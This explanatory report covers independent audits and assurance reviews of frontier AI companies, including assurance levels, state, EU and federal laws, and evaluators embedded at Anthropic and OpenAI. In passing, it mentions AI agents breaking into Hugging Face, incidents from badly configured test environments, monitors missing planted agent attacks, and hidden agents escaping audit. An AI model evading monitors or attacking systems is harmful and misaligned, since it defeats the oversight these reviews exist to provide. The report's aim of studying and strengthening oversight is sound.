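*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of such a review. The versions differ in who the reviewers are, what they see, how they judge compliance, what they disclose, when they do the work and how their findings affect the company's decisions. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to create security risks, add expense and possibly damage the company's reputation.

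More rigorous review usually makes these drawbacks worse. Written policies and interviews with managers are easy to review and would reveal little to a spy, but they show only what staff are supposed to do. Logs show what staff actually did, but leaking them would do more harm. The public learns almost nothing from a bare statement that a review took place. Full publication puts pressure on the company to fix problems, but may make its staff more guarded with the next reviewer. An accounting firm knows how to audit and keep secrets but may not understand AI, while a small group of AI researchers may understand AI but not know how to do either.

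### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of both compliance and adequacy. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An inspector could approve the chlorine store near the school without learning that the water company has a second one beside a hospital. Likewise, an AI company may protect its public product well but give much weaker protection to an internal model with wider permissions, or to the computers that store its models. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 began in badly configured test environments, which an audit of the public product could easily have missed.

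The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates:

| Level | Time and cost | What an auditor can conclude | What may escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Standard tests found no glaring problem in one system | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | The company did what it claims in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
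| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | The main safety claims hold across the company | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The claims hold even if the company is trying to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

A company might claim that a monitor checks every action of its AI agents. At AAL-1, auditors test the model through its ordinary interface and largely rely on what the company says about the monitor. At AAL-2, they sample logs, interview staff and rerun some of the company's tests, so they can say that the monitor worked on the systems they examined. At AAL-3, they may examine any system, and they use records of computing power to look for agents that the company did not mention. At AAL-4, they also verify those records with tamper-evident logs and hardware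 checks.

Only the lower two levels are practical so far. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and, at the earliest, AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2 because it included staff interviews and long access to internal data. At that level, auditors should also verify most or all of a company's safety case.

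To protect confidential information, the proposal borrows from company mergers, where a "clean team" sees a rival's confidential papers but takes no part in decisions those papers could influence. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, with penalties for leaks. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst about whatever they could not see, as financial auditors are allowed to do.

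To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. Companies could therefore still pay their own auditors at the only two levels practical today. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which already evaluate AI and would presumably get more work if companies adopted the proposal, though these co-authors may also know better than anyone what such an audit needs.

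To handle caveats, the proposal would have each audit report list its assumptions, and the report's conclusion would lapse if an important assumption failed. To detect such failures, software would monitor whatever changes daily, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and auditors would examine slower-changing matters such as governance in depth once or twice a year.

An adverse audit would not by itself stop a release. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers, investors and government buyers will insist on audits, so a company with a bad audit would lose money.

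### Legal duties in Illinois and Europe

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), only Illinois requires independent audits. Its law, SB 315, requires each large frontier developer to obtain one every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

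The developer chooses and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that, apart from the fee, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and that the fee may not depend on the result. Wilson Sonsini notes that the auditor can read unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes.

An auditor paid a fixed fee gets no bonus for a favourable verdict but still has reason to fear losing the client. If each annual audit pays $500,000, which is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for AAL-1, an auditor who hopes to be rehired for five more years could lose $2.5 million.

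Law firms describe what the audit covers slightly differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to the Act's requirements for safety frameworks. Either way, it is a compliance audit. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied", which leaves room for judgement. Suppose a company kept 39 of its 40 commitments but skipped testing whether its model could help with biological weapons. An auditor who counted commitments would probably pass the company, but one who weighed them by importance probably would not.

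The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A bad audit could help the attorney general win a fine, but a fine does not take a model off the market.

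The trade group CCIA objects that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The long delay before 2028 partly answers this objection. It also helps that Illinois asks for compliance audits, because a general auditing firm can do much of that work if it hires some AI safety specialists. This would not help with adequacy reviews, which depend much more on the specialists.

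The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI accounts for the shortage of qualified evaluators. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for severe risks. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company picks the evaluators and reports to the EU's AI Office. The requirement covers testing the model, not auditing the company's compliance or reviewing its whole safety argument.

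### California's list of qualified reviewers

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, has the state certify reviewers but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, have enough technical experts and are free from the control of the companies they assess. These organisations may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on their findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest.

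A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

SB 813 lets a company decide whether to commission a review and from whom. It prescribes no form of verdict, no public record of caveats and no procedure for closing them, leaving these to the parties. The designated organisations must report every year on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding, which should help customers tell a serious reviewer from one that approves cases without proper scrutiny.

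Earlier drafts of California's SB 813 were more ambitious. One would have created a commission to set both minimum compliance standards and "advanced" safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises another, under which certification might have protected developers from liability when their models caused harm.

The argument for such protection is that it would give companies a reason to volunteer for review. The danger is that victims would have difficulty suing over harm that the reviewers had overlooked. The final law drops the protection. In a lawsuit, an audit that meets the state's standards is relevant evidence but not conclusive. This seems a fair compromise, because a careful review does show that a company took some care, but it also leaves companies with less reason to ask for a review.

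### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that provides for both kinds of review. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit from developers that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Those that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also need continuing assessment by a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department:

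| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from a list of licensed verifiers |
| What is the verdict? | Whether the developer substantially complied | The same, with an explanation of any serious departures | Whether the safeguards are adequate, and what the developer should correct |
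| Where do the caveats go? | A redacted public report | A redacted public report | A full report to the Commerce Department and a redacted public one |
| Who closes them? | The next annual audit can check | The next annual audit can check | The verifier gives an opinion on the developer's response |
| What can an adverse verdict lead to? | State fines | Federal fines or a court order | A request for an emergency order, if catastrophe is imminent |

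The bill legally requires a company to follow its own framework, which could give a compliance audit more force. If the framework rules out releasing a model without a certain safeguard, a court could hold the company to that. But the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days and still meets the government's minimum requirements.

The adequacy assessment comes at least every six months and covers models that the company uses only internally. Suppose a verifier finds that a company's monitor misses one in five planted attacks by its AI agents, and recommends a second monitor. The bill then sets a timetable:

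- The verifier sends its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time.
- Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
- Within another seven days, the verifier signs an opinion on whether that is adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the opinion to the department and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

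This is close to an issue register, because the caveat has an owner, a due date for a response and an outside body to judge it. The weakness is that the bill sets a deadline for describing the second monitor but none for installing it, so a verifier could close the matter on a promise, as METR did with two points of wording in May 2026. The department can order another assessment to check the work, and its future rules could make some corrections compulsory. The verifier must also report within seven days of determining that the company's account is no longer accurate. The public would read about the faulty monitor in the redacted report, but the company would not have to publish the verifier's opinion on its response.

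The bill's definition of adequate safeguards is also open to question, because it accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had $100 billion in expected benefits but might cause a $5 trillion catastrophe, a verifier who simply compared the two in dollars would approve it as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 2%. By comparison, Buhl and colleagues gave an illustrative limit of one in ten million a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people or more. The verifier would also have to estimate a model's benefits, which takes skills that experts in AI safety may not have.

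#### What a bad assessment could stop

A verifier that finds the safeguards inadequate cannot block a release. If the verifier believes the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal requires a new finding. If the company asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order. Under Britain's nuclear rules, by contrast, nobody may start safety-related construction until the regulator is satisfied.

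The bill relies mainly on publicity and fines for the wide range of models between "adequate" and "imminently catastrophic", which have serious but less urgent problems. A company that failed to respond to the verifier at all could be fined up to $1 million a day, about a ninth of what a company at the $10 billion threshold spends daily on AI development. The bill does not list failing to make a recommended correction among the violations it penalises. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

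#### Competition, scarcity and legal protection

Fathom supports licensed verifiers mainly because it believes technology changes too fast for fixed rules, while competing verifiers can keep improving their methods. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly praises the bill for leaving technical standards out of the statute. But developers choose their verifier and may prefer one that is easy to satisfy. The bill guards against this mainly by letting the department revoke a verifier's licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately safeguarded.

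A verifier keeps its licence in that situation if it identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction, and the developer failed to act. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put their caveats in writing. QinetiQ had no such reason when it signed off the Nimrod safety case. Verifiers may also be tempted to write down every conceivable doubt, which would make the serious ones hard to find.

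The bill shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, unless wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, had noted a similar shield in a June draft. Some protection is probably necessary, because a small non-profit could not afford liability for a billion-dollar disaster. But this shield also covers verifiers who were merely careless. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting only auditors who follow established best practices.

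A newsletter article, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, objects that if very few organisations qualify as assessors, the wait for one could keep new companies out of the market. The bill limits this problem by requiring licensed verifiers only for the largest developers, and only once a verifier with spare capacity exists. It also orders Congress's audit office to report every year on the supply of verifiers and their independence. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since even $5 million a year for an assessment would be 0.15% of the yearly AI spending of a company at the $10 billion threshold. It will be harder to find people who understand frontier models well enough and don't already work for the companies that make them.

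According to the same article, Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review and thinks private audits alone are not enough. A government reviewer would not need to please developers, but it would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

Six months is also a long time between assessments, because a company could release several models in that period. The bill requires the company to publish its own risk assessments by the time each model comes out, but it does not require the company to wait for the verifier. However, the verifier must issue a supplemental report within seven days of determining that a new model has invalidated an earlier finding.

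OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026. That month, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill is meant to override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, so if it passes, Illinois's audits might never begin.

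### Evaluators inside the companies

By the end of 2026, none of the American laws had produced a review. The reviews then under way in the United States depended on promises by the companies.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. Later that month, both companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary accord at the White House to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who would pay these evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

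Anthropic moved first, announcing METR's employee-like access on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to the Arabic-language site Elbadil, the METR team received laptops, office space and the internal tools that staff use every day, and Anthropic encouraged its employees to talk to them as openly as to colleagues. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that employees may share nearly everything except customers' data, legal material and details of how the models are built.

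Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, with only METR in the top one. Anthropic may redact only previously agreed kinds of information from its reports, and METR may tell readers about the redactions. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without permission. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers of a favourable report need to know which tier it came from, because Anthropic could have suppressed an unfavourable one from the lowest tier.

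OpenAI's terms had been stricter in June, when METR (2026) disclosed that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's evaluation of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol.

The consultancy Accenture is a more awkward choice. Anthropic pays it directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and a business partnership can create much the same interest in that company's success. Accenture's size is an advantage, because it could survive losing Anthropic as a client more easily than a small specialist could.

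METR takes no fees, but its investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to an article on the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI* page. METR also used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. It could hardly have paid that much for every investigation. Anthropic is discussing pilots with non-profits that would bring their own funding.

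OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would matter particularly for embedded evaluators, because much of the benefit of working inside a company comes from what people there tell them. Illinois's law will require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns, but concerns raised through it will still go to the company.

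On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and the planned investigations, but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge because they did not give the assessors the same access as an employee. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz thought plausible, and did not mention the pledge.

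As with Anthropic's arrangement, the company chose the reviewers, and nobody outside it can require it to resolve the reviewers' caveats or hold back a model. Access matters more when evaluators lack this power. An assessor who sees only the material for an agreed investigation may do that job perfectly and never learn that somebody left a test environment connected to the internet.
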